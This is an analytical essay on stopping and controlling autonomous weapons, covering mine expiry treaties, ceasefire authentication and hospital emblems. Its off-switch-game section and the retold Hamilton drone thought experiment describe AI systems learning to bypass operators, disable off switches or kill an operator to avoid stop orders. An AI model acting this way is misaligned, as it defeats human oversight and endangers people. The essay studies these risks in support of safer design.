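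States agreed more than a century ago that some weapons must expire. Under the 1907 convention on naval mines that Sparrow cited, drifting mines must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them", which is very close to a rule about link loss. Moored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed. The convention applies only if every country in the war is a party. The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that it has never strictly applied in any war since, but that it has influenced customary law.

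A later treaty on land mines, *Amended Protocol II* (1996), set numerical standards for expiry. It has 107 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. At least 90% of anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance, such as by artillery or aircraft, must self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that makes it inoperable, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

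The backup lets the treaty set such a strict limit without requiring a nearly perfect timer. If one mine in ten fails to self-destruct, and the backup independently fails for one in 100 of those, only one in 1,000 remains dangerous. An army could do the same with a drone by combining a software clock with a separate electrical timer that cuts power to the weapon. The two would have to be independent, since a single software fault could otherwise disable both.

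A weapon can also use its clock to follow an instruction that its owner gave in advance. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposed a "safety switch" for autonomous weapons that would let a weapon tell from its own time stamps that a ceasefire timetable had come into effect. This works for a ceasefire with a known starting time, but not when an officer suddenly realises that a target is a school.

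### When an attempt to stop a weapon looks like an attack

Interference, unknown transmissions and approaching vehicles can all be signs of an enemy attack, but a weapon's own side may produce the same signs while trying to stop it. If an armed ground robot stops responding, headquarters might transmit at high power from a new position, then try an emergency channel, and finally send engineers in a truck to switch the robot off by hand. Software that classes strong unknown signals as jamming, and vehicles driving straight at the robot as threats, would count each attempt as further evidence of an attack and might fire on the engineers.

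Developers can easily overlook this error. People try unusual ways of stopping a weapon mainly when the usual one has failed, so examples are likely to be rare in training data and tests. If the software learns from recordings in which nearly every vehicle approaching at speed was hostile, it will probably treat the engineers' truck as hostile too.

In the Patriot incidents of 2003, the Tornado's silence helped make it look hostile, and the F-16 pilot mistook a friendly radar for an enemy one. Nobody in either case was trying to send a stop order, so these incidents show only that silence and friendly signals can look hostile during a war.

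Land mines are a closer comparison. Some have an anti-handling device, which goes off when someone tampers with the mine. It is meant to stop enemy soldiers from clearing a minefield, but it reacts the same way to a humanitarian deminer. *Amended Protocol II* bans mines designed to be set off by the magnetic or other non-contact influence of an ordinary mine detector, though it does not ban anti-handling devices in general. It also bans anti-handling devices that can still work after a self-deactivating mine has stopped working, since the device could then kill someone removing a mine that no longer served any purpose.

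Musandu anticipated that tampering or interference with the safety switch might make a weapon fire when nobody wanted it to, and called this an "induced attack". The proposal includes a sensible protection against contradictory instructions: if the rules conflict about a target, the weapon waits for fresh sensor data and cancels any pending action. But another rule has the weapon respond to hostile action by attacking the source or its "supporting structures". If the software misclassified a burst of friendly transmissions as hostile action, the weapon could attack its own headquarters. The paper includes no code or tests, so nobody can say how often that would happen.

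A better rule would be that a failed attempt to stop a weapon must never make it more likely to fire. The weapon would ignore a message that failed authentication, and its permission to fire would still expire on schedule. It would also need separate evidence of an attack, such as incoming fire, before firing at an approaching vehicle. This would weaken the weapon's self-defence, because an enemy could drive up to a ground robot and capture it. An army might accept that risk for a machine with nobody aboard, but not for one guarding soldiers in a barracks.

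### The off-switch game

A verified order stops a weapon reliably if it cuts power to the firing circuit. The order is less certain to work if it relies on software that has learned through trial and error which actions earn the most reward, because being stopped may earn little reward.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this problem with a simple mathematical model of a robot and a human. The robot moves first and has three options:

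- It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch.
- It can announce what it intends to do and wait, so that the human can either allow the action or switch the robot off.
- It can switch itself off, which scores zero.

The score measures how good the outcome is for the human. The robot tries to make the score as high as possible, but it is uncertain how the human would score the action.

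To apply the model to a drone, suppose its software estimates an 80% chance that an attack is lawful and worth 10 points to its commander. It estimates a 20% chance that the attack would kill a protected person, which would score minus 30. If the drone attacks at once, its expected score is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If it waits for an operator who always judges correctly, the operator will allow the good attack and stop the bad one, so the expected score is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting is better by 6 points because the operator has information the software lacks.

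Suppose the developers give the software 10 points for each target it destroys, whoever is inside, and nothing else affects the score. Attacking at once scores 10. If the operator stops one attack in five, waiting for the operator's decision scores 8 on average. Stop orders lower the average score by 2 points, and the reward does not count the people they save. If the system can find a way around the operator, training will tend to reinforce that behaviour because it scores higher, even if the system has no anger at the operator or instinct for survival.

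Real operators also make mistakes. If the operator in the example makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the attack is good or bad, the expected score for waiting becomes

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 30 × e = 8 − 14e.

This is higher than 2, the score for attacking at once, as long as the operator is wrong less than about 43% of the time. If the software is instead 95% sure that the attack is lawful, attacking at once scores 8 and waiting scores 9.5 − 11e, so waiting is better only if the operator is wrong less than about 14% of the time. The more confident the software is, the less human error it takes to make ignoring the operator worthwhile. A follow-up paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), similarly describes how a robot that is too certain of what a human wants, and knows the human to be irrational, has less incentive to let itself be switched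 off.

That incentive is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. A forged stop order is an even worse guide than the toddler's, because the enemy will try to stop exactly the attacks that the drone's commander wants. Software that reasoned as in the game would therefore have good reason to ignore stop orders if many of them were forged. Authentication makes stop orders harder to forge, which also gives the software better reason to obey the ones it accepts.

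The game suggests that designers should build in uncertainty about the objective, so that the software treats a stop order as evidence that the attack was a mistake. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot with more uncertainty than the facts justify becomes less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. They also conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct. Detectors are often overconfident in conditions unlike those in their training, so a weapon whose software relied on their scores would tend to be hard to correct.

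The model covers a single decision and assumes that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about the objective. With other sources, the robot might do better by disabling the switch, gathering the information and deciding for itself. The model also assumes that the robot can ask the human and get an answer, which a drone without a link cannot do.

The model does not apply to much narrow military AI. A detector that draws boxes around tanks cannot take any action that affects its off switch, so it cannot learn to avoid being stopped. The problem becomes realistic when developers train software to plan a whole mission, reward it for results and give it enough freedom to affect its own communications.

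### The rogue drone that never flew

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London a story that seemed to show such a system turning on its operator. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reproduces the society's account of the talk. In his story, a simulated drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human making the final decision on each attack. When the operator told it not to attack some of the sites, the drone killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower the operator was using to stop it.

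No such test took place. Hamilton later told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that the Air Force would not need to run it to realise that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied running any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) says that nobody has explained where the thought experiment came from. It cites a BBC report that several experts in defence and AI had been "very sceptical" of the original story.

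The story is still a fair illustration of how a bad reward can work. Deducting points for killing the operator discourages one way of avoiding a stop order, but the drone still loses points whenever it obeys. The developers would have to anticipate and penalise every other way of avoiding the order.

However, the story depends on an odd design, because destroying the tower helps the drone only if it may attack unless a human forbids it. The War Zone asked how the drone could have attacked if it needed human approval for each strike. If it needed explicit approval, and its software could not override that requirement, losing the tower would leave it unable to earn any more points.

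## Ceasefire, capitulation and weapons that keep fighting

A weapon with good authentication rejects any order that its own side did not send. That is the right behaviour during a war, but when the war ends, a lawful order to stop may come from the enemy, or there may be nobody left who can send an order that the weapon will accept.

The problem mostly concerns weapons that can keep operating after the people who deployed them have stopped fighting, such as mines, underwater vehicles and ground robots left guarding a road. A quadcopter with a half-hour battery will usually be on the ground before anyone signs a ceasefire or surrender.

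### When an enemy's order counts

In a ceasefire, each side promises to stop fighting and then orders its own forces to stop. Neither side gains authority over the other's weapons, so a drone can go on ignoring whatever the enemy transmits, as long as its own headquarters can still reach it.

Capitulation can transfer command, obliging forces to obey their former enemy. The act that Germany signed at Reims on 7 May 1945, included in *The German Surrender Documents* (1945), required the German High Command to order all its forces to cease active operations at 23:01 the next day. It also had to ensure that they carried out any further orders from the Allied and Soviet commanders. An earlier surrender, signed on 4 May, covered only the Netherlands, Denmark and north-west Germany, so for a few days a unit's duty to stop depended on where it was.

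It may also be unclear who has the right to capitulate, and a programmer cannot settle that question in advance. In 1940, French forces overseas had to choose between a government that had signed an armistice with Germany and Charles de Gaulle, a general in London who rejected it.

The Allies wrote the surrender instructions for German submarines but had the German High Command transmit them, because they did not expect the crews to obey orders that came directly from the Allies. Software could do something similar. The defeated side's headquarters would sign a message naming the victor's public key. The weapon would check that signature as usual, and from then on it would also accept stop orders signed by the victor. That key could be limited to stop orders, so that the victor could not use it to make the weapon attack.

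However, this is also the message an enemy would most like to forge, or to force the staff of a captured headquarters to send. A cautious designer might therefore program the weapon never to accept it, but then nobody could hand the weapon over to a victor, even if every surviving general wanted to.

### The submarines of May 1945

On the afternoon of 4 May 1945, Admiral Karl Dönitz, Hitler's successor, ordered all German submarines to cease hostilities and return to base. According to the British official history, quoted in Hoheisel-Huxmann's *Der Fronteinsatz des Ubootes U 2511* (2000), many of the 45 submarines in the Atlantic did not receive the order, some ignored it, and only eight obeyed at once. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Victory in Europe*, an official American account, records that submarines sank a steamer off Rhode Island on 5 or 6 May and two merchant ships off Scotland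 on 7 or 8 May, though their captains may never have heard the order.

After the general surrender, Allied instructions went out every two hours until further notice. Repeating a message works well when reception is poor. If a submerged boat has a 10% chance of receiving each broadcast, and the chances are independent, it has a 72% chance of receiving at least one in a day and a 98% chance in three days.

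Repeating the message does not make anyone believe it, though. The instructions told each captain to surface and stay there, report his position in plain language, throw his ammunition overboard and make his torpedoes safe. Obeying would leave a boat easy to find and unable to defend itself, so an enemy trying to destroy the fleet might have sent the same instructions.

Heinz Schaeffer, who commanded U-977, did not believe the surrender signals were genuine. He told US Navy interrogators that they were uncoded and signed "Allied Committee", which convinced him that they did not come from the German High Command (Op-16-Z, *Report on the Interrogation of Prisoners from U-977*, 1945). In his memoir, he describes an earlier coded signal that seemed to come from headquarters (excerpted in Schaeffer, 2004, in *German U-Boat Surrender 1945*). He distrusted that one too, because he thought the enemy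 must have broken the cipher. This suspicion was reasonable, since the Allies had been breaking German naval codes.

Otto Wermuth of U-530 gave a similar explanation. According to *Resume of Interrogation of Lieut.(j.g.) Otto Wermuth*, he received the surrender order on his regular wavelength and took it for an enemy trick. The American naval attaché's report comments that Wermuth almost certainly knew it was authentic. Both captains had other reasons to disobey, since they feared captivity and hoped for better treatment in Argentina, where they arrived in July and August. Neither reported attacking anyone on the way, so both had stopped fighting, whatever they believed about the order.

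The crew of U-234 found a better way to check whether the surrender order was genuine. They did not have the current series of radio signals and had picked up only fragments of the news. Op-16-Z's *Report on Interrogation of the Crew of U-234* (1945) describes long arguments on board after the order arrived on 10 May. The crew reported their position because they heard other submarines obeying. Replies from a dozen familiar crews are much harder to forge than a single order.

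A modern weapon could easily end up in U-234's position. If an army changes its keys every month, a vehicle that has been out of contact for six weeks will reject a genuine order signed with the new key. It could stand down when it hears other weapons doing so, but an enemy who knew this would imitate them.

*The Surrender of the U-Boat Fleet 1945* (Boyd, 2025), a review of a history of the 156 U-boats at sea or in European ports, reports that the vast majority surrendered on 7 May or shortly afterwards. According to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, one captain who brought his boat to Britain still insisted that the surrender was a ruse to let Germany and the Allies fight the Russians together. People can act on an order they only half believe, but a weapon cannot do this if it relies on a signature check that either passes or fails.

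### Hiroo Onoda and the order from his major

The Japanese intelligence officer Hiroo Onoda went to the Philippine island of Lubang in late 1944 with orders to hold out and never surrender. Leaflets announcing the end of the war reached him in 1945. Over the years, search parties left him newspapers, letters and family photographs. By his own account, he examined these for mistakes and concluded they were enemy forgeries. He and three companions kept raiding local farms, and by the usual count they killed about thirty islanders.

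By 1974 Onoda was alone. A young Japanese traveller found him, but Onoda would stop fighting only on the orders of a superior officer. The Japanese government traced his former commander, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, who had become a bookseller. Taniguchi flew to Lubang that March and read out an order to cease operations, and Onoda obeyed.

Onoda's test was excellent at resisting forgery, and no enemy ever talked him into surrendering. But it also made him reject genuine messages for more than 28 years. The war ended for him only because Taniguchi, by then a bookseller, was still alive. If Taniguchi had died, Japan could have sent another officer or perhaps a general, and Onoda might have changed his mind. But if a weapon accepts only orders signed with one key and that key is lost, nobody can persuade it to accept a different signature.

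Keys are especially likely to be lost at the end of a war, because soldiers destroy secret material to keep it from the enemy. Wermuth threw his log and secret books overboard before entering port. Staff at a headquarters about to fall would probably erase their drone keys for the same reason, and could then no longer recall the drones.

Armies can keep spare copies of the key that stops their weapons. Suppose each of five officers has a 30% chance of dying or becoming unreachable in the last month of a war, independently of the others. If only one holds the key, there is a 30% chance that nobody can use it. If all five hold copies, that chance falls to 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, but a single traitor can stop every weapon. Splitting the key so that any three of the five must cooperate protects against a single traitor, but leaves a 16% chance that too few officers will be available. These figures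 no longer hold if all five work in the same bunker, because one missile could kill them all.

### Mines, which take no orders

Ordinary mines cannot receive orders, which protects them from forged ones but also means that a surrender does not disarm them. The 1945 terms required German officers to deliver charts of the minefields within 48 hours. The navy also had to disconnect its controlled minefields, which operators could switch off. Crews had to sweep the rest. German sailors working mainly under the Royal Navy cleared more than 2,700 mines by January 1948, in a force that had over 28,000 people and nearly 400 vessels at its peak.

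Later mines can at least expire. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, formally *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), limits how many may fail to do so. If an army scatters 50,000 anti-personnel mines from aircraft, up to 5,000 (10%) may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and up to 50 (one in 1,000) may still be dangerous after 120 days.

The mines' timers work even if no headquarters survives. But each timer runs from the day the mine lands, so if a ceasefire begins on day 5, many of the mines may stay active until day 30.

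The strict figures also do not cover every mine. For remotely delivered mines aimed at vehicles, the treaty requires expiry mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and sets no failure rate. The treaty does not cover anti-ship mines at sea. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines need no timer if they lie inside a fenced, marked and guarded area. The army must clear them before it abandons the area, unless it hands the area to another state's forces, who take on responsibility for maintaining the fence and clearing the mines. This is a workable way to hand over a weapon that cannot receive an order, provided the weapon stays where it was placed.

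### Arrangements for stopping weapons after a war

Besides the methods these precedents suggest, an international treaty organisation could in principle keep sealed codes for stopping autonomous weapons when the fighting ends. This idea adapts a plan in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), written for a group that campaigns for robot arms control. The plan is meant to prove after an attack that a person ordered it, and does not include stop codes. The army would keep a full record of each firing command, and a tamper-resistant box would compute a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the record. The treaty organisation would collect the hashes.

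| Arrangement | Who proposed or used it | Does it work if the commanders are dead? | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | States, for land mines; Musandu's safety switch would follow a ceasefire timetable | Yes | The enemy tampers with the clock to disarm the weapon early, or the owner agrees to a ceasefire just before the other side's weapons expire |
| Stop codes held by a third party | An extension of Gubrud and Altmann's record-keeping | Yes | A spy or blackmailer obtains the codes and disarms a whole army during the war |
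| Codes exchanged in a ceasefire | The Allies demanded all German naval codes in 1945 | Only if someone can still hand them over | One side holds some codes back, or uses the other's codes to prepare an attack |
| Agreed recall zones | The Allies, for submarines in 1945 | Only if the weapon already stores the zone and a signal or date for going there | One side ambushes the returning weapons, or disguises an attack as a return |

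Stop codes held by a third party need far more protection than records held by one. Gubrud and Altmann point out that anyone who stole their database would get only meaningless strings, whereas a thief with stop codes could decide a battle. States would have to trust the organisation holding the codes, its guards and its computers for as long as the weapons remained in service. Few would accept this for the weapons they depend on most, though they might for mines or sentry robots.

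Enemies need less trust to exchange codes that stop each other's weapons if the codes expire quickly. For example, each code could stop a weapon for 24 hours, and each side could give the other a new one every morning. If one side breaks the ceasefire, the other stops handing over codes, and its own weapons work again within a day. A day might still be long enough to lose a war, so an army would probably exclude some weapons from the arrangement.

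Amended Protocol II contains a milder version of this exchange. After active hostilities end, each side must give the other its records of mines in areas it no longer controls. But while either army is still in the other's territory, either side may withhold records for security reasons. A ceasefire often begins in that situation, and negotiators would probably demand the same exception for stop codes.

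The 1945 recall plan guarded against disguised attacks by making the submarines harmless and easy to see. They had to stay on the surface, fly a large black or blue flag by day and show lights at night. Those in northern waters were to follow a set route to Loch Eriboll in Scotland and arrive in daylight. A returning ground robot could similarly unload its gun and switch on a beacon, if it were designed to.

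A code that suspends a weapon is also safer than one that destroys it, because a suspension can be reversed. On 5 May 1945 Dönitz's staff apparently sent submarine crews the codeword to sink their own boats, then cancelled it within eight minutes. Crews still sank 87 boats that day. Some may have preferred this to surrender, but cancelling the order could not recover a boat that had already sunk.

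### When two automatic systems answer each other

A weapon that keeps firing after a ceasefire can also restart the war. For example, a ground robot might fire on a supply truck at two in the morning, six hours after the fighting officially stopped. If both sides have systems that locate the source of incoming fire and shoot back, they could exchange fire while the officers who could explain the mistake are asleep.

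Let r be the average number of new shots that each shot provokes. If r is below 1, the exchange ends after an average of 1/(1 − r) shots, including the first. With r at 0.5, that is two shots. If every shot provokes two more and each reply takes five seconds, the tenth round of replies consists of 1,024 shots and comes 50 seconds after the robot's first shot. Ammunition would eventually run out, but perhaps not before a person had ordered a larger attack.

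Neither side's leaders can safely end the fighting alone, because switching off their own system leaves their troops under fire. They have to reach the enemy's leaders, convince them that the first shot was an accident and agree on a moment to stop, which takes minutes at best.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls the extreme version a flash war, after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which trading programs reacted to one another and wiped out a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. It also cites MonsterMind, an American system for automatically blocking cyberattacks, revealed by a leak in 2014. It was suggested that a future version might retaliate without human involvement. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) describes how border patrol systems could start firing on each other by accident,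 and how commanders or their software could then escalate.

These are analogies and scenarios, and the comparison with markets is imperfect. Trading programs can trade again in milliseconds, but guns need shells, and missiles take time to arrive. The loop also requires weapons that attack the source of incoming fire. A warship's missile defence that only shoots down missiles does not trigger return fire from the other side's system. Still, a brief period with r above 1 can be enough to ruin a ceasefire that neither army trusts.

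People have sometimes broken such loops. Hendrycks and colleagues recount how, during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American depth charges exploded around a Soviet submarine that was out of radio contact. Its crew did not know whether a war had started, much as the German crews of 1945 did not know whether theirs had ended. The captain and the political officer agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo, but a third officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded the captain to wait for orders from Moscow. The story supports keeping people in charge, but less strongly than it seems to, because two of the three officers were ready to fire.

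### How large a disaster could follow

Researchers disagree about whether errors like these could lead to a global catastrophe. Clarke and Whittlestone "find it hard to tell a plausible story" in which autonomous weapons cause one directly. They think the war crimes that might result from using such weapons in battle would fall well short of that scale. But they also write that the spread of these weapons would probably make a global catastrophe more likely.

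Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, use cost estimates to test whether killer drones could directly cause a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years. The physicist Anthony Aguirre estimated that small killer drones might cost $100 each. If half of them fail and delivery doubles the cost, killing 100,000 people takes 200,000 drones and $40 million. At that rate, killing a million people would take two million drones and $400 million, which many governments could afford.

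Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could obtain enough drones soon, citing a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 military attack drones in a decade. That argument is now outdated, because Ukraine alone builds millions of drones a year. Their other reasons hold up better. An attacker would have to bring the drones within range of victims on several continents, and states that want to kill on this scale already have nuclear weapons. Ukraine's experience in the war also suggests that a 50% success rate is very optimistic, since jamming and other defences stop many drones.

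Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, note that a physical weapon runs out of fuel and ammunition. They compare a single rogue machine to an industrial accident, and consider military software that attacks computer networks a more credible danger because it does not need supplies. The comparison is fair for one robot that does not receive a ceasefire order, but it is less reassuring for ten thousand robots with the same faulty software, even though they too would eventually run out of supplies.

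Hendrycks and colleagues call autonomous weapons an "on-ramp" to catastrophe, an argument that does not depend on the weapons' own killing power. Leaders may start wars more readily if none of their own soldiers will die, and each side may automate more because it expects the other to. In their example, a government accepts a 10% chance of human extinction to avoid a 99% chance of losing a war.

Whether that choice is rational depends on how much worse the government considers extinction than defeat. Even if automation removed all risk of defeat, its expected harm would be lower only if 0.10 times the harm of extinction were less than 0.99 times the harm of defeat, which means extinction would have to be less than about ten times as bad as defeat. Almost nobody would defend that valuation in public, but a dictator who expects to be executed after a defeat might act on it.

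Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "directly". Maas and colleagues doubt the direct route but think that combining AI with nuclear weapons is considerably more dangerous. Clarke and Whittlestone describe software that wrongly warns of an imminent attack, and AI that makes hidden nuclear launchers easier to find, which could tempt their owner to use them early. The indirect route is more plausible than a massacre by drones alone, but several things would have to go wrong in succession, and nobody has good estimates of how likely each one is. Dubber and Lazar note that nuclear-armed states have signalled a shared preference for keeping AI out of launch decisions. If they keep to it, a person would still have to believe a false alarm before ordering a launch, though they might have only a few minutes to question it.

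## Design limits and tests that reduce these errors

An army can make many of these errors rarer without improving the weapon's recognition, by restricting what the weapon may attack, where, and for how long.

### Attacking weapons instead of people

An autonomous weapon attacks whatever fits its target profile, so the profile is a natural place to restrict it. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons policy, proposes attaching rules to the profile. For example, a rule could forbid any profile that a human body can fit.

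In 2006, the American naval engineer John Canning proposed limiting what armed robots could attack by themselves. "Let machines target other machines," he wrote, "and let men target men." His robots could attack enemy weapon systems on their own but would ask a human operator before targeting people (The Register, 2007). He wanted to avoid the expense of assigning an operator to each armed machine.

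The strictest version of this idea that Sparrow examined allows a weapon to attack only unmanned machines, which removes the need to recognise surrender because nobody is aboard. In 2015 Sparrow thought armies would have little reason to build such a weapon, but armies now face so many drones that a weapon for attacking only drones is clearly useful. However, a robotic tank can look just like a crewed one, and some vehicles may be able to operate either way. An enemy could also protect a robotic tank by putting a dummy in its hatch.

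Another design limit lets the weapon attack only forces that are firing at the time. This helps protect both surrendering soldiers and civilians, since soldiers who are shooting have not surrendered and civilians rarely shoot. Enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing whenever the weapon came near. Sparrow points out that this would not be perfidy, because they would only be trying to escape attention. The weapon could still stop troops in a trench from firing by staying overhead, but it could not attack troops who were advancing or digging in without firing.

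Canning preferred to destroy the enemy's weapons and spare the people holding them. He imagined robots that would cut up rifles with diamond-tipped saws. Sparrow doubts that this approach is practical, because a shot powerful enough to disable a field gun can kill its crew, and a hit on a ship's gun can hole the ship. So-called non-lethal weapons have a similar problem, because rubber bullets can hit people in the eye and gas can suffocate people with asthma. People who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked even with non-lethal weapons, so the weapon still has to recognise surrender.

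This objection is correct, but the limit is still useful. If a mistaken attack kills its victim 20% of the time instead of 90%, the same number of recognition errors causes less than a quarter as many deaths. For example, if a robot mistakenly saws through a farmer's hoe, the farmer will probably survive.

### Limits on domain, area and time

Sparrow thinks that confining autonomous weapons to certain kinds of warfare offers the best chance of making them useful without this ethical problem. For example, CAPTOR, an American mine that released a homing torpedo, attacked only enemy submarines under water, where there are hardly any civilians. Submarines usually surface to surrender, so CAPTOR was very unlikely to hit one that had surrendered. A small risk remained, because a submarine can also surrender by underwater telephone while submerged.

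Most wars involve people on land, where this solution is not available. An enemy submarine could avoid such a mine by staying on the surface, though it would then be easier to find and attack with other weapons. Limiting a weapon to the deep sea also makes stop orders harder to deliver, because seawater blocks most radio signals.

On land, an army can instead limit the weapon to a small area for a short time. The main benefit is that a person can look at the area just before the attack and their information will still be fairly fresh. Suppose an operator checks a stretch of road and sees no protected person who might fit the target profile. Suppose also that such people arrive at random, on average one every five hours. The chance that at least one has arrived after t hours is

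1 − e^(−t/5).

The chance is about 5% after 15 minutes and 63% after five hours. A 15-minute limit therefore makes the operator's check much more useful, whatever the software can recognise. Like expiring permission, it also limits how long the weapon can keep operating if a stop order fails to reach it.

Enemy troops can hide until a short time limit expires, or move out of a small permitted area. They may also transmit false satellite-navigation signals that make a drone calculate that it is inside the permitted area when it is over a village. A drone that also compares the ground below with a stored map is harder to mislead.

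### Surrender beacons

States could give soldiers a signal that machines recognise easily, instead of training weapons to recognise gestures. Sparrow considers a "surrender beacon", a device that sends an internationally agreed signal on an agreed frequency. Aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles could plausibly carry one. Sparrow finds it harder to imagine every infantry soldier with a beacon, and considers it "wildly implausible" that militias and insurgents would equip their members.

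The beacon also leaves the recognition problem unsolved unless it is the only way to surrender to a machine, because the weapon still has to recognise raised hands. But if it is the only way, a soldier who has lost his beacon, or whose battery is flat, cannot surrender.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 soldiers in an area want to surrender, and 45 of those have a working beacon. That leaves 955 soldiers not sending a signal, of whom 950 are still fighting. A weapon that treats anyone not sending a signal as hostile would be right about 99.5% of these soldiers, which would pass a 0.99 firing threshold. It would also attack all five who wanted to surrender but had no working beacon, even if they raised their hands.

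Sparrow regards it as contestable whether a designer does enough by making the weapon respond to a surrender beacon that every unit has to carry. This might be enough, since no arrangement can guarantee that every attempt to surrender succeeds. But it is hard to accept under current law, because Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender and does not require any equipment. A beacon would therefore be a poor replacement for gesture recognition, though it would be useful alongside it.

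Beacons would also make false surrender as easy as pressing a button. An army that wanted its soldiers to fight to the end could take their beacons away. This is a realistic worry, given the reports of Russian drones attacking Russians who tried to surrender.

### Emblems that weapons can read

The case for a machine-readable signal is stronger for hospitals, because they stay in one place and already use an emblem. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) reports that hospitals hit by mistake in Afghanistan and Yemen were on lists of places not to attack. It adds that most of the attacks on hospitals in Yemen came during short-notice targeting, when planners may not check such lists properly. The paper proposes a shared network that would pass reports about protected places to people and machines on all sides.

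*A next generation protective emblem* would have the hospital signal directly to the approaching weapon. The exchange has five steps:

1. The hospital constantly transmits a radar signal containing its position and a secure code.
2. The weapon receives the signal and uses satellite navigation to work out where it is relative to the hospital.
3. It asks a database whether a protected site is on record at that position and whether the code is genuine.
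4. It sends a radio signal to an electronic tag at the hospital and waits for a reply.
5. When the reply arrives, it abandons the attack and leaves the area.

The proposal could help with protected buildings but not with surrendering soldiers or stop orders. Every weapon would need extra receivers and software, and armies would have to refit or retire old ones. The exchange also depends on several links that an enemy can jam. If the weapon cannot reach the database, the fallback is to ask a person, but the same jamming may prevent that. The designer then has to choose whether the weapon attacks or holds fire when the check is incomplete. Attacking endangers a hospital, while holding fire lets anybody with a copied transmitter stop the weapon.

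Hinck and colleagues recognise that a signal that automatically stops weapons would be tempting to misuse. A person might see through a red cross painted on a barracks but can't see a fake electronic signal, and a drone with a poor link may not even report that it spared something. They recommend digital certificates like those that websites use, which a central authority could cancel after misuse. They add that the authority could cancel all of an offending side's emblems. That would be a bad response, because genuine hospitals would lose the signal even though their patients had done nothing wrong. An army could also switch off its weapons' emblem receivers and blame a software fault.

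Mobile medics cannot carry a radar transmitter. For them, *A next generation protective emblem* proposes marking weapons instead of protected people, with a radio tag on every hand-held weapon in the world. An autonomous weapon would attack only people with a tag, so a farmer would be safe without owning any device. This is the better default for civilians, but any fighter could gain protection by pulling the tag off his rifle. Soldiers would have a strong reason to do this because the tag would also reveal their position to the enemy. The tag also could not show whether a soldier was holding his rifle or had just laid it at his feet.

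### What a missing emblem proves

If hospitals adopt an electronic emblem, the lack of one will be almost no evidence that a building is military, because ordinary homes will not have one either. Suppose a city has 10,000 civilian buildings, including 100 hospitals and clinics, and 50 military buildings. About 0.498% of all the buildings are military. If 90 of the medical buildings have a working emblem, 9,960 buildings do not, of which 50, or about 0.502%, are military.

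As more hospitals adopt the emblem, its absence becomes stronger evidence that a building is not a hospital. Once nearly all of them have it, an officer looking at a building that might be a clinic may take the missing signal as reassurance that it is not one. This endangers hospitals that cannot join the scheme, which could be the poorest or those whose generators have run out of fuel.

### The state of the Red Cross digital emblem

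The Red Cross is developing a digital emblem, which the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* describes as a signal to people conducting cyber operations that a computer system belongs to a hospital or humanitarian organisation. It would not help a drone recognise a field hospital on the ground.

The ICRC presented a prototype in Geneva on 9 July 2026. According to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, several national Red Cross societies have tried it, but testing and refining it further will take several years, and nobody yet knows what it will cost. States would also have to add it to the law. They could amend an annex to Additional Protocol I, which already defines a flashing blue light for medical aircraft, or negotiate a new protocol, which would take longer.

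Engineers are still working out technical standards. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the main body for internet standards, began work in July 2025. The ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, is planning a report called *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*, with a target date of January 2028.

*Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) sets out the working group's draft requirements. Anyone must be able to verify that an emblem is genuine without the owner noticing, because attackers will not look for emblems if doing so warns the target. The owner must also be able to remove the emblem without leaving any trace of it, because displaying it can increase the risk of attack. Devitt and colleagues cite evidence that Russia and Syria deliberately attacked medical facilities, and a list of genuine hospitals would help anyone who wanted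 to do the same.

These requirements conflict with the five-step emblem for weapons, in which the weapon sends the hospital a signal. *A next generation protective emblem* counts this warning as an advantage, because people might have up to 30 seconds to leave the building before a missile arrives. An army attacking a suspected command post would see the warning as a reason to switch the system off.

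Proposals also differ on who should control the digital emblem. Hinck and colleagues favour a central authority and suggest the ICRC. But D'Cunha and Vignati, who both work for the ICRC, write in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (2026) that no international body should control the emblem or approve each use. The competent authorities on each side would decide, as they do for painted emblems. This avoids giving one organisation the power to remove every hospital's signal, but an army would have to trust certificates issued by its enemy.

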